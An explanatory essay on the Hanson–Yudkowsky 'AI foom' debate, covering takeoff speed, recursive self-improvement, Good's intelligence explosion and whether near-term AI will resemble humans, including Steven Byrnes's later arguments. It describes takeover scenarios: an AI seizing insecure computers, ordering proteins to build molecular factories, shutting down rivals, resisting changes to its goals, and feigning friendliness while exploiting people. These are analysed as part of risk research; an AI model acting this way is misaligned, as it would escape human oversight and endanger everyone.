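# AI foom and human-like AI: the debate over sudden takeoff and whether near-term AI will resemble us

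## The two questions in the debate: how fast, and how human

The AI-foom debate is a long-running disagreement about what will happen once artificial intelligence reaches roughly human ability. It is mainly between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to improve its own design could go very quickly from modest ability to more power than the rest of the world has, and that it would end up having little in common with earlier AI. Hanson expects AI to grow along with the wider economy, with many firms supplying systems of similar ability. He also expects near-term AIs to be a good deal like us, because they will take over work that humans have shaped around themselves.

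How fast AI will take off and how closely it will resemble us are separate questions, though people often treat them as one because a sudden leap by a single machine sounds likely to produce something strange. A very human mind could in principle take off fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes two chapters on emulations, which are software copies of human brains: Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" by guest contributor Carl Shulman. It is also possible for a very alien mind to arrive gradually, as a product sold by many companies.

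### What "fast" refers to

Takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" or "slow" refers to how long that takes. Superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, lies somewhere past the end of takeoff. Foom is a type of fast takeoff that is sudden (days to months), large, and confined at first to one system or project.

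In November 2008, Hanson paraphrased Yudkowsky's view as a single computer going "in a few days" from below human intelligence to smart enough to take over the world. Hanson supplied that timeframe himself; Yudkowsky's reply described a threshold above which self-improvement runs away, but gave no timetable. Elsewhere in the exchange, Yudkowsky said his theory was strong enough only for loose, qualitative conclusions.

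A takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and global if many firms and countries go through it together. Yudkowsky once told Hanson that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been the better title for one of Hanson's posts, and much of their argument is about that distinction. Hanson also expects a fast takeoff. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to him, quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years. But Hanson finds it very unlikely that one project would have the acceleration to itself.

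Recursive self-improvement would drive a foom. AI would do the research that produces better AI, which would then do that research better. In 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind a program that literally redesigns itself "right down to the level of machine code". The looser definition, in which AI does AI research, suits present systems better because of how developers build them.

### Language models and ems

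Most of today's leading AI systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called weights) used in many layers of simple arithmetic. Training has two stages.

In the first, developers gather a huge body of text, most of it written by humans, and cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that really does come next, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability which the network gave to that token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the total penalty is

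L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the network, which learns whatever lowers the penalty. Because people wrote most of the text, a good way to lower the penalty is to get better at predicting what a person would write next.

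The second stage is post-training. Developers usually start by training the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human ratings, from a second network trained to predict such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Text prediction, the first stage, favours output that resembles a human author's, while an automatic check favours anything that passes, whether or not a human would have done it that way.

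The resulting system has very little source code in the 2008 sense. The program that runs the network is fairly short, and nearly everything the system can do is stored in billions of weights that no engineer wrote and nobody can read like a program. The system has no obvious way to improve itself by editing its own code, but it can help with the experiments, data and training runs that lead to a successor. This loop is what people now mostly mean by recursive self-improvement.

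An em, Hanson's word for a brain emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would have to scan the brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell in it responds to signals, and run the whole thing on a large enough computer. Nobody has done this for a human. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson writes that he expects owners could easily copy, speed up and improve ems. He also thinks their similarity to us has a drawback. Ordinary software differs so much from people that each does some jobs better than the other. Ems, he says in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, would be such close substitutes for humans that if they were much better at any job, they would probably be better at most.

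### Four ways to resemble a human

"Human-like" can mean at least four things in this debate, and a single sentence may shift between several of them. Hanson writes in Quillette that AIs would be "designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans" to fit into roughly human-shaped social roles. That covers thought, conduct and position in society.

An AI could be human-like in its inner workings, the processes by which it gets to its answers. An em would be, because it runs a copy of the processes in someone's head. An AI could also be human-like in its behaviour, which is what it does as seen from outside. The classic test of behaviour is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Hanson wrote in April 2023 that the best AIs seemed to pass it.

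Values are what a system pursues or cares about. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson claims we are already giving AIs tendencies to value things like love, art, law and markets. An AI that kept caring about liberty when nobody rewarded it would have a human-like value. Social role is the place a system occupies among people. An AI that keeps a firm's books, answers to a manager and loses the account if it does the work badly has a human role, whatever goes on inside it.

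A system can have one of these without another. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, can fill the role of a chess opponent. But it learned from the rules and from games against itself, not from human play, and there is no reason to think it has human values. An em is nearly the opposite. Its inner workings are human, but if its owner runs ten thousand copies of it at a thousand times normal speed, it holds a position in society that no human has held.

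Behaviour and values are the hardest pair to separate in practice, because behaviour is most of the evidence we have about values. An employee who plans to steal from the till tomorrow looks much like an honest one today. Hanson grants that AIs may act strangely in unusual situations, and may deceive when they can get away with it, but he replies that humans do the same, which is why we test and monitor them. Human values are also not necessarily good ones, since a faithful em of a cruel man would share his cruelty.

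Hanson's claim about resemblance also applies only for a limited time. In the "mind children" essay, he says that future AIs will differ from us in many ways, and he looks forward to far more spectacular kinds of minds than ours. He still calls them our descendants because they will inherit parts of our culture. But descendants can differ greatly from their ancestors, as birds do from dinosaurs, so the essay's argument about inheritance doesn't establish how much the AIs of the next decade or two will be like us.

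### From Good's machine to the 2024 debate

The argument for runaway improvement predates both men's involvement. Irving John Good, a British mathematician then working at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The writer Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in his 1993 essay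 *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and "the Singularity" became a common name for the idea, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The first steps are hard to fault. It follows almost from the definition that the machine could design a better one. But this isn't enough for an explosion. Suppose each generation of machine takes as long to build as the one before and adds only half as much ability. Each machine would be better than the last, yet total ability would never pass a fixed ceiling. Good doesn't say in the passage how long a generation takes or how much it adds, and most of the later argument about speed is an attempt to answer those questions. He also compares his machine with any one clever man, while thousands of people design machines together, with shared tools and results. A machine could beat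 each of them individually and still be slower than the whole group. Good's "far surpass" may be meant to cover this, and running many copies of the machine might also make up the difference, but the argument needs an extra step to show it.

"Intelligence explosion" now usually means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI's contribution to AI research. Some writers reserve the term for growth without bound in a finite time.

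Retellings of the paper tend to omit two other points. Good wrongly thought that such a machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. He also thought that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, so the intelligence explosion he originally described would have started from a machine partly modelled on us. He spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings.

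Hanson and Yudkowsky took the matter up on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that they then shared. Yudkowsky posted a sketch of his position in June 2008, and the main exchange began that November, with Shulman and the economist James Miller joining in. A post by Hanson from 18 November, "Setting the Stage", shows how much the two agreed on. Both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both thought it would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. (Both figures are Hanson's, and the second is only a floor.)

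In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the first machine intelligence to be hand-coded, meaning that people would write the program directly, using a few big insights and many small ones. The program could then read and rewrite itself. Hanson expected ems to come first. He guessed that they would take two to six decades, arriving between 2028 and 2068, and he accepted the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that hand-coding was many decades from success. Neither had in mind a network that learns from a huge amount of human writing.

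That makes it hard to score either of them on resemblance. A hand-coded mind would have only the human habits somebody put in, while an em would have all of them from the start. A language model falls somewhere between the two, because it picks up a great deal of human behaviour from text without containing a copy of anyone's brain. Hanson's thinking later widened. In a grant proposal to the funder Open Philanthropy, he listed three routes to human-level AI: emulations, a relatively steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. He proposed to study a world that arrives by the second. But even in 2023 he described ems as far more "human" than other kinds of AI, so his claim that near-term AIs will resemble us should be read as weaker than what he would claim for ems.

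The two men debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Two years later, Yudkowsky's institute published the collected volume, which contains the blog posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's roughly 150-page technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

Hanson returned to the subject because of language models. He wrote the two 2023 essays after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month moratorium on some AI research. By then, AI's resemblance to humans had become central to his argument. He complained that people were "othering" AIs, treating them with suspicion as dangerously different from us. He was still making this complaint on 25 September 2026, when he posted "Don't Other AIs" on *Overcoming Bias*.

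In between, Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and holds a position close to Yudkowsky's. Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) was released on 8 July and runs a little over two hours. Shapira meant it as the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 debate. His write-up, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, traces much of the disagreement to what each of them measures. Hanson looks at how fast machines take over human jobs, and on that basis thinks human-level AI could be a hundred years away. Shapira sees a trend "going like a freight train" because he looks at how many kinds of task AI can do and how well. Shapira wrote this account after spending hours going back over the recording for better replies, so Hanson might well explain the disagreement differently.

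In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gives his own probability of doom as about 50% and Hanson's as below 1%. These figures measure something different from the 2008 ones, which were for a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Doom means a catastrophe for humanity, which could happen without foom, and foom could in principle produce an AI that treats us well.

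## The case for foom through self-improvement

In his case for foom, Yudkowsky mostly tries to fill the gap in Good's argument by showing that each generation of machine would add a lot of intelligence and take little time to build. He worked this out in the 2008 blog posts and at greater length in his 2013 technical report.

### An optimiser that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky starts from optimisation, by which he means steering towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Natural selection optimises slowly and without foresight, and it took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains. Human brains optimise much faster and have produced farming, writing, science and computers in a tiny fraction of that time.

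Yudkowsky accepts that inventions lead to further inventions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Hanson's gradual view with gears that lead to steam engines and steam engines that lead to railways. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky traces a similar path from farming to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. But he thinks the brains doing the inventing stayed roughly the same throughout, since people who made money from the steam engine couldn't spend it on faster neurons or a better memory.

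An AI could improve itself through ordinary programming work. Suppose its developers ask it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start the next job with a better memory. If that job also improves part of its own design, it can carry that improvement into the job after it.

Yudkowsky compares this with two ways of using a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the money has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the payments grow. With y for the amount and m for the rate, spending the income gives dy/dt = m, a straight line, and reinvesting it gives dy/dt = my, which has the exponential solution y = e^(mt). He doesn't believe anyone can predict a real AI's progress by solving such equations. He concludes only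 that growth before the loop closes is a poor guide to growth afterwards.

That seems right, but a self-improvement loop isn't enough for foom by itself, because growth could fall short of the old trend as easily as exceed it. Two of Yudkowsky's own examples fell short. An optimising compiler translates programs into machine code that runs faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Say the first pass makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to find more speedups. The second pass then brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and it never gets past 25%. The other example is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for rewriting rules, and it became champion at a space-fleet war game. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat pruning its rules by hand.

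### The chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the return on cognitive reinvestment as the crucial quantity. This is the extra problem-solving ability a system gains by using its existing ability to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers. He illustrates this idea with the first nuclear reactor.

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team tested a huge pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new splits that each split causes. A burst of activity dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the pile's 56th and 57th layers, so his team held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods and pulled the last one out bit by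 bit. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off, until mid-afternoon, when it kept rising. By then k was 1.0006. If k had been 0.9994, the pile would have looked almost the same, but the radiation would have levelled off again.

The same arithmetic works for improvements. Take a first gain of size 1, and let every gain trigger another that is k times as large. After n more rounds the total is

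1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

If k is 0.9, the total can never pass 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 times the first gain. Fifty rounds after the first, the new gain is about half a percent of the first. If k is 1.1, the gain in that round is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 times the first, and the total so far is about 1,280 times the first gain.

But a round can take any length of time. With k at 1.1, gains double about every seven rounds. If the generation time (the length of one round) is a day, they double in about a week. If it is six months, because every new design needs a long training run and a lot of testing, they take more than three and a half years to double.

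Fermi's pile took two minutes to double its output because it needed late neutrons to keep k, the multiplication factor, above one. These are the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come out when the fragments of split atoms break down further. Yudkowsky says that if the prompt neutrons, which come out at once, had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction would have been 1,200 times faster with the same multiplication factor.

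Foom therefore needs a high k and a short generation time, a combination he calls "prompt supercritical". An AI would have to find large improvements in software, or in computing power that it could rent or steal quickly, without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory. He argues that it would prefer these quick improvements anyway. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour, with the proceeds reinvested, returns more than six thousandfold in a year, far more than one that takes the whole year to return a hundredfold.

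### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky describes what the world would look like at three values of k. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose a quantity of thought w yields an improvement of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the improvement is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that improvement to w raises the next one to 6.915, and repeating the step leaves the first three decimal places unchanged. In such a world, engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the money.

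If k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion". AIs do a growing share of the world's work, and growth speeds up across the whole economy, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of it. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

He expects foom if k is well above one and the generation time is short. In his scenario, an AI at a hedge fund, university, government or company such as Google begins a series of improvements that doesn't level off. It rewrites its software and acquires more computers. Eventually it can predict how proteins fold, so it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. In 2008 he expected all this to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The 2013 report is vaguer, allowing "months or years" or "days or seconds"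 just for the stretch between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence.

The protein step, which Yudkowsky placed late in his scenario, has largely happened without the rest of it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system with no general intelligence, largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of single proteins, and no molecular factories followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because Yudkowsky allowed for the AI doing "something else even more clever" instead.

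Yudkowsky's posts suggest several things besides the loop itself that might push k past one. A slowly improving AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, and even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only 10 times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would run on the larger base of computing power. It could also gain what *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* calls insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He expects a sharp jump when an AI learns to do AI theory as human researchers do. He also has a category called "magic" for advances that we can't foresee, just as Victorians couldn't have foreseen nanotechnology. The possibility of such advances is a good reason to be unsure how fast an AI could improve, but not much of a reason to expect foom in particular, because unforeseen obstacles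 are just as possible.

The reactor comparison has limits, and Yudkowsky admits some of them. An AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, whereas uranium atoms all split in much the same way. A commenter on the post also pointed out that Fermi had a theory that let him calculate that something would happen at layer 57. Yudkowsky had no such theory of AI, and in 2013 he agreed that we know too little about cognitive algorithms to make such predictions.

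Another problem arises if k changes along the way. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.05 every round as the easy improvements run out. Gains then grow for ten rounds, to nearly 11 times the first one, before they shrink, and the total levels off at about 118 times the first gain. People living through those ten rounds might well call it an explosion, but a k above one at the start doesn't settle whether it would end in superintelligence. That would depend on whether 118 times the first gain is enough to get there.

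Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a process that feeds on itself like this should either stall or explode. He thought steady growth at a pace humans could follow would require the law of diminishing returns to be exactly right. I find this the least convincing step in the argument. The equation dy/dt = my gives steady exponential growth for every positive value of m, slow or fast. The world economy has reinvested its gains for generations and has grown roughly exponentially without stalling or exploding. He would reply that it did so with unchanged human brains. That is a fair reason to expect a different growth rate once the brains can change, but it doesn't make moderate rates especially unlikely.

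### What he takes from human evolution

Yudkowsky argues that k could be well above one near human level by pointing to human evolution, the only process we know of that has produced human-level minds. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. Our brains are about four times as large as theirs. Yet humans can do linear algebra and travel to the Moon, and chimpanzees can't. A fairly modest set of changes to the brain seems to have had enormous effects.

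In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that one improvement made the next possible. Modelling other apes might have led to modelling oneself, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit a rival. "We fell up the stairs," he writes. He says the fossil record can't show which step came first or why.

The 2013 report gives a more careful version of this argument. If each step up in intelligence were far harder than the one before, each should have taken evolution far longer than the last. But it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a closer look leads to about the same conclusion. And evolution got these results by blind trial and error, so a designer who understood the mind it was changing ought to do much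 better.

He also cites brain size as evidence. The human brain uses around 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and more thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for something like the immune system. But brains grew over the course of human evolution, so he infers that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worth having. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on light in total.

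This is good evidence against the view that every step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. It's weaker evidence for foom, because natural selection was improving brains from outside, so the record contains no self-improvement loop, as Yudkowsky himself says. At most it suggests how hard intelligence is to improve, and we then have to imagine an improver that becomes more capable as it goes. His argument also works best if the pressure on our ancestors to become cleverer was fairly steady. The report says elsewhere that it was probably increasing, and in that case steady progress might have hidden diminishing returns. The record also stops at humans. Beyond that point, he relies on the absence of any known reason for the difficulty to jump just above human level, and on how badly designed we seem to be, given that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their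 heads.

Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so much of our success, including reaching the Moon, may belong to the species and not to the individual brain. Hanson explains it largely by culture. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, and an AI can't get the same benefit again. He answers that we may be only about 1% of the way over, because humans share knowledge slowly, in words, while AIs could copy whole skills from each other. He then gives a reply to that answer and a reply to the reply, without really settling the question. I think the chimpanzee comparison shows that small design changes can have large effects, but it doesn't show how likely those effects are.

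### Why one project would pull ahead

The argument so far would also fit a world in which thousands of AIs improve together, but Yudkowsky expects a local takeoff. He again uses apes as an example. Our ancestors kept pulling away from the ancestors of chimpanzees because useful genes didn't pass between the two. Knowledge does pass between countries. He points out that China was growing by about 8% a year, against 3% in Australia, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Whether AI projects behave more like species or like countries depends on how easily improvements spread from one project to another. In 2013 he thought AI designs were so varied that an improvement to one would often be useless to the rest, and he expected leading projects to keep secrets.

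But his main reason for expecting a local takeoff is speed. Suppose two projects improve along the same curve, seven days apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.3% ahead, but if it doubles every day, the leader is ahead by a factor of 128. He thinks such a lead could let the first AI shut down its rivals or limit their growth. If returns are extreme enough, it hardly matters how open the field is, because nobody else will make the same discovery in the few seconds before the first AI has used it.

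His other reasons have weakened. He was already less sure in 2013, because open-source chess programs had improved faster once people shared their code. Today's leading language models have much the same basic design, and developers can cheaply transfer abilities between projects by training one model on another's answers. A local takeoff now depends almost entirely on the leading project improving faster than its discoveries spread to others.

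The argument then depends mostly on k, the return on reinvestment, and on how long each round of improvement takes. If k is high and each round takes hours, the local takeoff more or less follows. If k stays close to one, or each round takes months of experiments, there would be no foom even if Yudkowsky is right about apes and calculus.

### Why the result should be strange

Yudkowsky's argument for an alien AI begins with the space of possible minds, meaning every kind of mind that somebody could in principle build. Humans take up a very small part of it because we share one basic brain design. His orthogonality thesis is that the rest contains minds with almost any preferences, including very capable minds. He supports this by describing a system that predicts how many paperclips would result from each possible action, connected to something that carries out the action with the highest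 number. If the system is very good at predicting, it will be very good at getting paperclips, without ever needing to care about people.

He argues that human traits come from our particular history. Humans have selfish preferences and fight in groups for clear evolutionary reasons. The members of an insect colony share a genetic fate and seem to cooperate without comparable trouble, as do the cells of a single brain. An AI without our ancestry would have no reason to share our quarrels or affections.

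This shows that an intelligent machine needn't have human values, but not how likely it is to lack them. Developers build the minds they know how to build, using data that today is mostly human writing, so the result isn't a random pick from all possible minds. Yudkowsky also expects nearly all capable minds to share some habits. Whether an AI's goal is to fill the galaxy with happy people or with giant cheesecakes, he expects it to seek energy, materials and more intelligence, and to resist changes to its goals. Humans seek resources too, so even his strange AI would behave like us in some ways.

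The next step in the argument is repeated redesign. The first version of an AI might think in a somewhat human way, perhaps because its builders copied ideas from the brain. But our brains are full of workarounds for neurons that fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and a mind on fast chips could drop those workarounds. After a hundred rounds of redesign, the AI's inner workings might have little in common with ours or with those of the first version, so tests of the early versions might be of little use for predicting what the later ones do.

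The step is plausible for inner workings. It doesn't work for values, and the reason is in a footnote to the 2013 report. An AI that wants paperclips, Yudkowsky writes there, won't change itself to want something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. By the same reasoning, an AI that starts with "nice" preferences will keep them. So on his own theory a foom could preserve human-like values through any number of redesigns, if the AI had them to begin with and was careful enough in copying them. (An early AI with muddled goals, or one that was clumsy at redesign, might lose them by accident.)

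The case for alien values therefore has to rest on the first version. Here Yudkowsky argues that human values contain a great deal of information, and that no short instruction such as "make humans happy" captures them. Getting most of that information right wouldn't be enough either. If you dial nine-tenths of his phone number correctly, he says, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to him. This is a strong argument about an AI whose goals a programmer has to write down, but it would apply equally to an AI that took fifty years to develop. Foom makes a mistake in those goals worse by leaving people almost no time to notice and correct it.

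### What Yudkowsky later revised

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that a huge increase in computing power would do little for a stupid algorithm. In the 2013 report he called attempts to predict AI by plotting computing power "entirely pointless", although he also said he knew relatively little about the returns on size. But he listed, as one way a foom might start, somebody with money running algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale" on an unprecedented amount of computing power. Language models came about in roughly that way, though no foom followed.

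Yudkowsky has since said that deep learning, the method behind language models, scaled and generalised earlier than he had argued to Hanson. Larger training runs made systems good at a wide range of tasks before any system could redesign itself. This supports his old suspicion that general ability might not need thousands of separate hand-made tools, but it also weakens the link he drew between great ability and self-redesign.

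His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still claims that machines can go far beyond human ability and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no second chance. But the AI in it is now a trained network rather than a hand-coded program, and the book argues that learning to predict human text doesn't make a system human-like internally. Its argument for alien values now starts with training. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving children, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Training that rewards good answers might similarly produce drives that no developer chose, and it could do so before the AI had redesigned itself.

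## The case for a sudden new kind of AI

Yudkowsky's foom requires an AI that keeps improving itself. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects an equally sharp and local takeoff even if no AI ever does that. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence, and that someone will eventually find the right kind. After that, he thinks, it will take very little work to get from an obscure research project to a machine far more capable than humans. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

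### The cortex as proof

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning from experience. For readers who doubt this, he points out that the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome. (The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits a letter, and much of it has nothing to do with brains.) Like Yudkowsky, he stresses that the brain's design barely changed while humans went from living on the savannah to building rockets.

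Nobody knows how the cortex does this. There are dozens of theories, but they have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes points out that if one of the theories were correct and complete, engineers could turn it into a program that does whatever a human cortex does. So at least one very general learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

Byrnes thinks an AI built on this algorithm could learn a new job without people or other AIs having to adapt it first. Humans already learn this way. A person can get good at steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control after a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning their brain. Economists, by contrast, tend to expect people to do a lot of research to fit AI to each industry, while enthusiasts for language models expect other AIs to do that research.

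The proof is sound but limited. Brains exist, nobody has copied the way they learn, and a program that learned like one would be very capable. But 750 megabytes is a loose upper limit, and the program could be far longer than the code that trains a language model. Even a simple algorithm can also take years to get working well.

### What he thinks language models lack

Byrnes's test of general intelligence is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this. AIs in 2025 could do parts of the work, but people had to assign the tasks and keep the work on track. He believes language models will never pass the test, whatever post-training or extra tools they get, but he declines to defend that belief in the post.

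He gives some hints about why. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become capable quickly but have little to draw on beyond what humans already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't start producing grammar.

*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that science needs people to come up with ideas, keep the ones that work, and build on them indefinitely. Someone who notices a mistake in their thinking can permanently change what they know. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can build on a new idea only within its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once.

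### From obscurity to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a human would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for its training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and he expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of that, or about 2 × 10²². He grants that training on a single gaming card might take many months, and thinks researchers would instead use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, ten H100s would finish in 23 days if they never sat idle. That is close to his guess of a couple of weeks to get from random weights to adult human ability. He bases these estimates on his views about which computations the brain performs, and again doesn't argue for them in the post.

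His estimate of the research needed is just as low. He guesses that the new approach will need 0 to 30 person-years of work to go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence, which is at most what fifteen people could do in two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs take over AI research and, by his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

The estimate is so low partly because the gap starts late. Language models already do so much that few people will notice or pay for a rival approach until it can do something language models can't. Byrnes thinks the rival would need nearly all the ingredients of superintelligence to reach that point. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started from random play and took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go well past it. Once developers had a human-level AI,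 they could also give it more neurons, run it faster and make a million copies that share what they learn.

He explains how this differs from the usual argument with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect language models to take off fast usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that effort will rise even faster as AIs join the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to stay low from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so ordinary effort by a small team would be enough. Self-improvement might shorten the last part, but he thinks an AI that good at AI research would already be good at everything else, so the disputed part of the takeoff would be over by then.

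He estimates that the approach would take between zero and two years to go from irrelevant to superintelligent. At the low end, a single training run might cover that whole range within a week. He starts counting while the approach is still well below human ability, so takeoff in the usual sense would take up only part of that time. He doubts that the developers would release anything along the way, because their engineers would have easier and more valuable work on the next version.

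Cheap training makes it harder to see why the takeoff would stay local. Byrnes himself says that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once they knew how, and any of them could presumably repeat the leader's run within weeks. He argues that a lead of a few weeks may be enough, because the first superintelligence could take over chips and use them to take over more. That is possible, but a local takeoff would then depend on the first team keeping its method secret, or on its AI moving very aggressively and very early.

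### A brain-like algorithm without human values

Byrnes calls this future AI "brain-like", but he means only that its algorithm would resemble the brain's. He says in *Foom & Doom 2* that these AIs wouldn't be brain emulations (ems) and wouldn't necessarily have human-like drives.

He expects their motivations to differ from those of language models because they would get their abilities differently. When a language model writes a word that forms part of a skilful plan, he says, the explanation is 99% that people write such words in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random weights has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a correct one. Text prediction raises that to 0.1%, and post-training raises it to 30%. Post-training makes a large practical difference to anyone who wants a proof, but it contributes only about 8 doublings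 of the probability (log₂(300)), while text prediction contributes about 156 (log₂(10⁴⁷)). That makes the share of imitation 95% rather than 99%, which still supports his general point.

A model that imitates people tends to pick up their habits, and friendly behaviour in human writing usually doesn't conceal a plot. A brain-like AI would instead learn by reinforcement. It would build a model of the world, use it to predict where a plan leads, and choose the plan that its past rewards have taught it to prefer. Byrnes imagines such an AI watching a man queue for ice cream. The AI learns that people who queue get ice cream, but this doesn't make it want to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Similarly, it could learn everything about how kindness works by watching people, without becoming kind.

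Humans learn partly by reinforcement too, but most of us aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks this is because evolution gave us rewards for things like compassion and fitting in, through the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding them is a large part of his research. If developers simply reward a brain-like AI for results, he expects it to treat people as things to exploit and to act friendly for as long as that helps it. Its values would be much less like ours than a language model's are, even though its inner workings would be more like ours.

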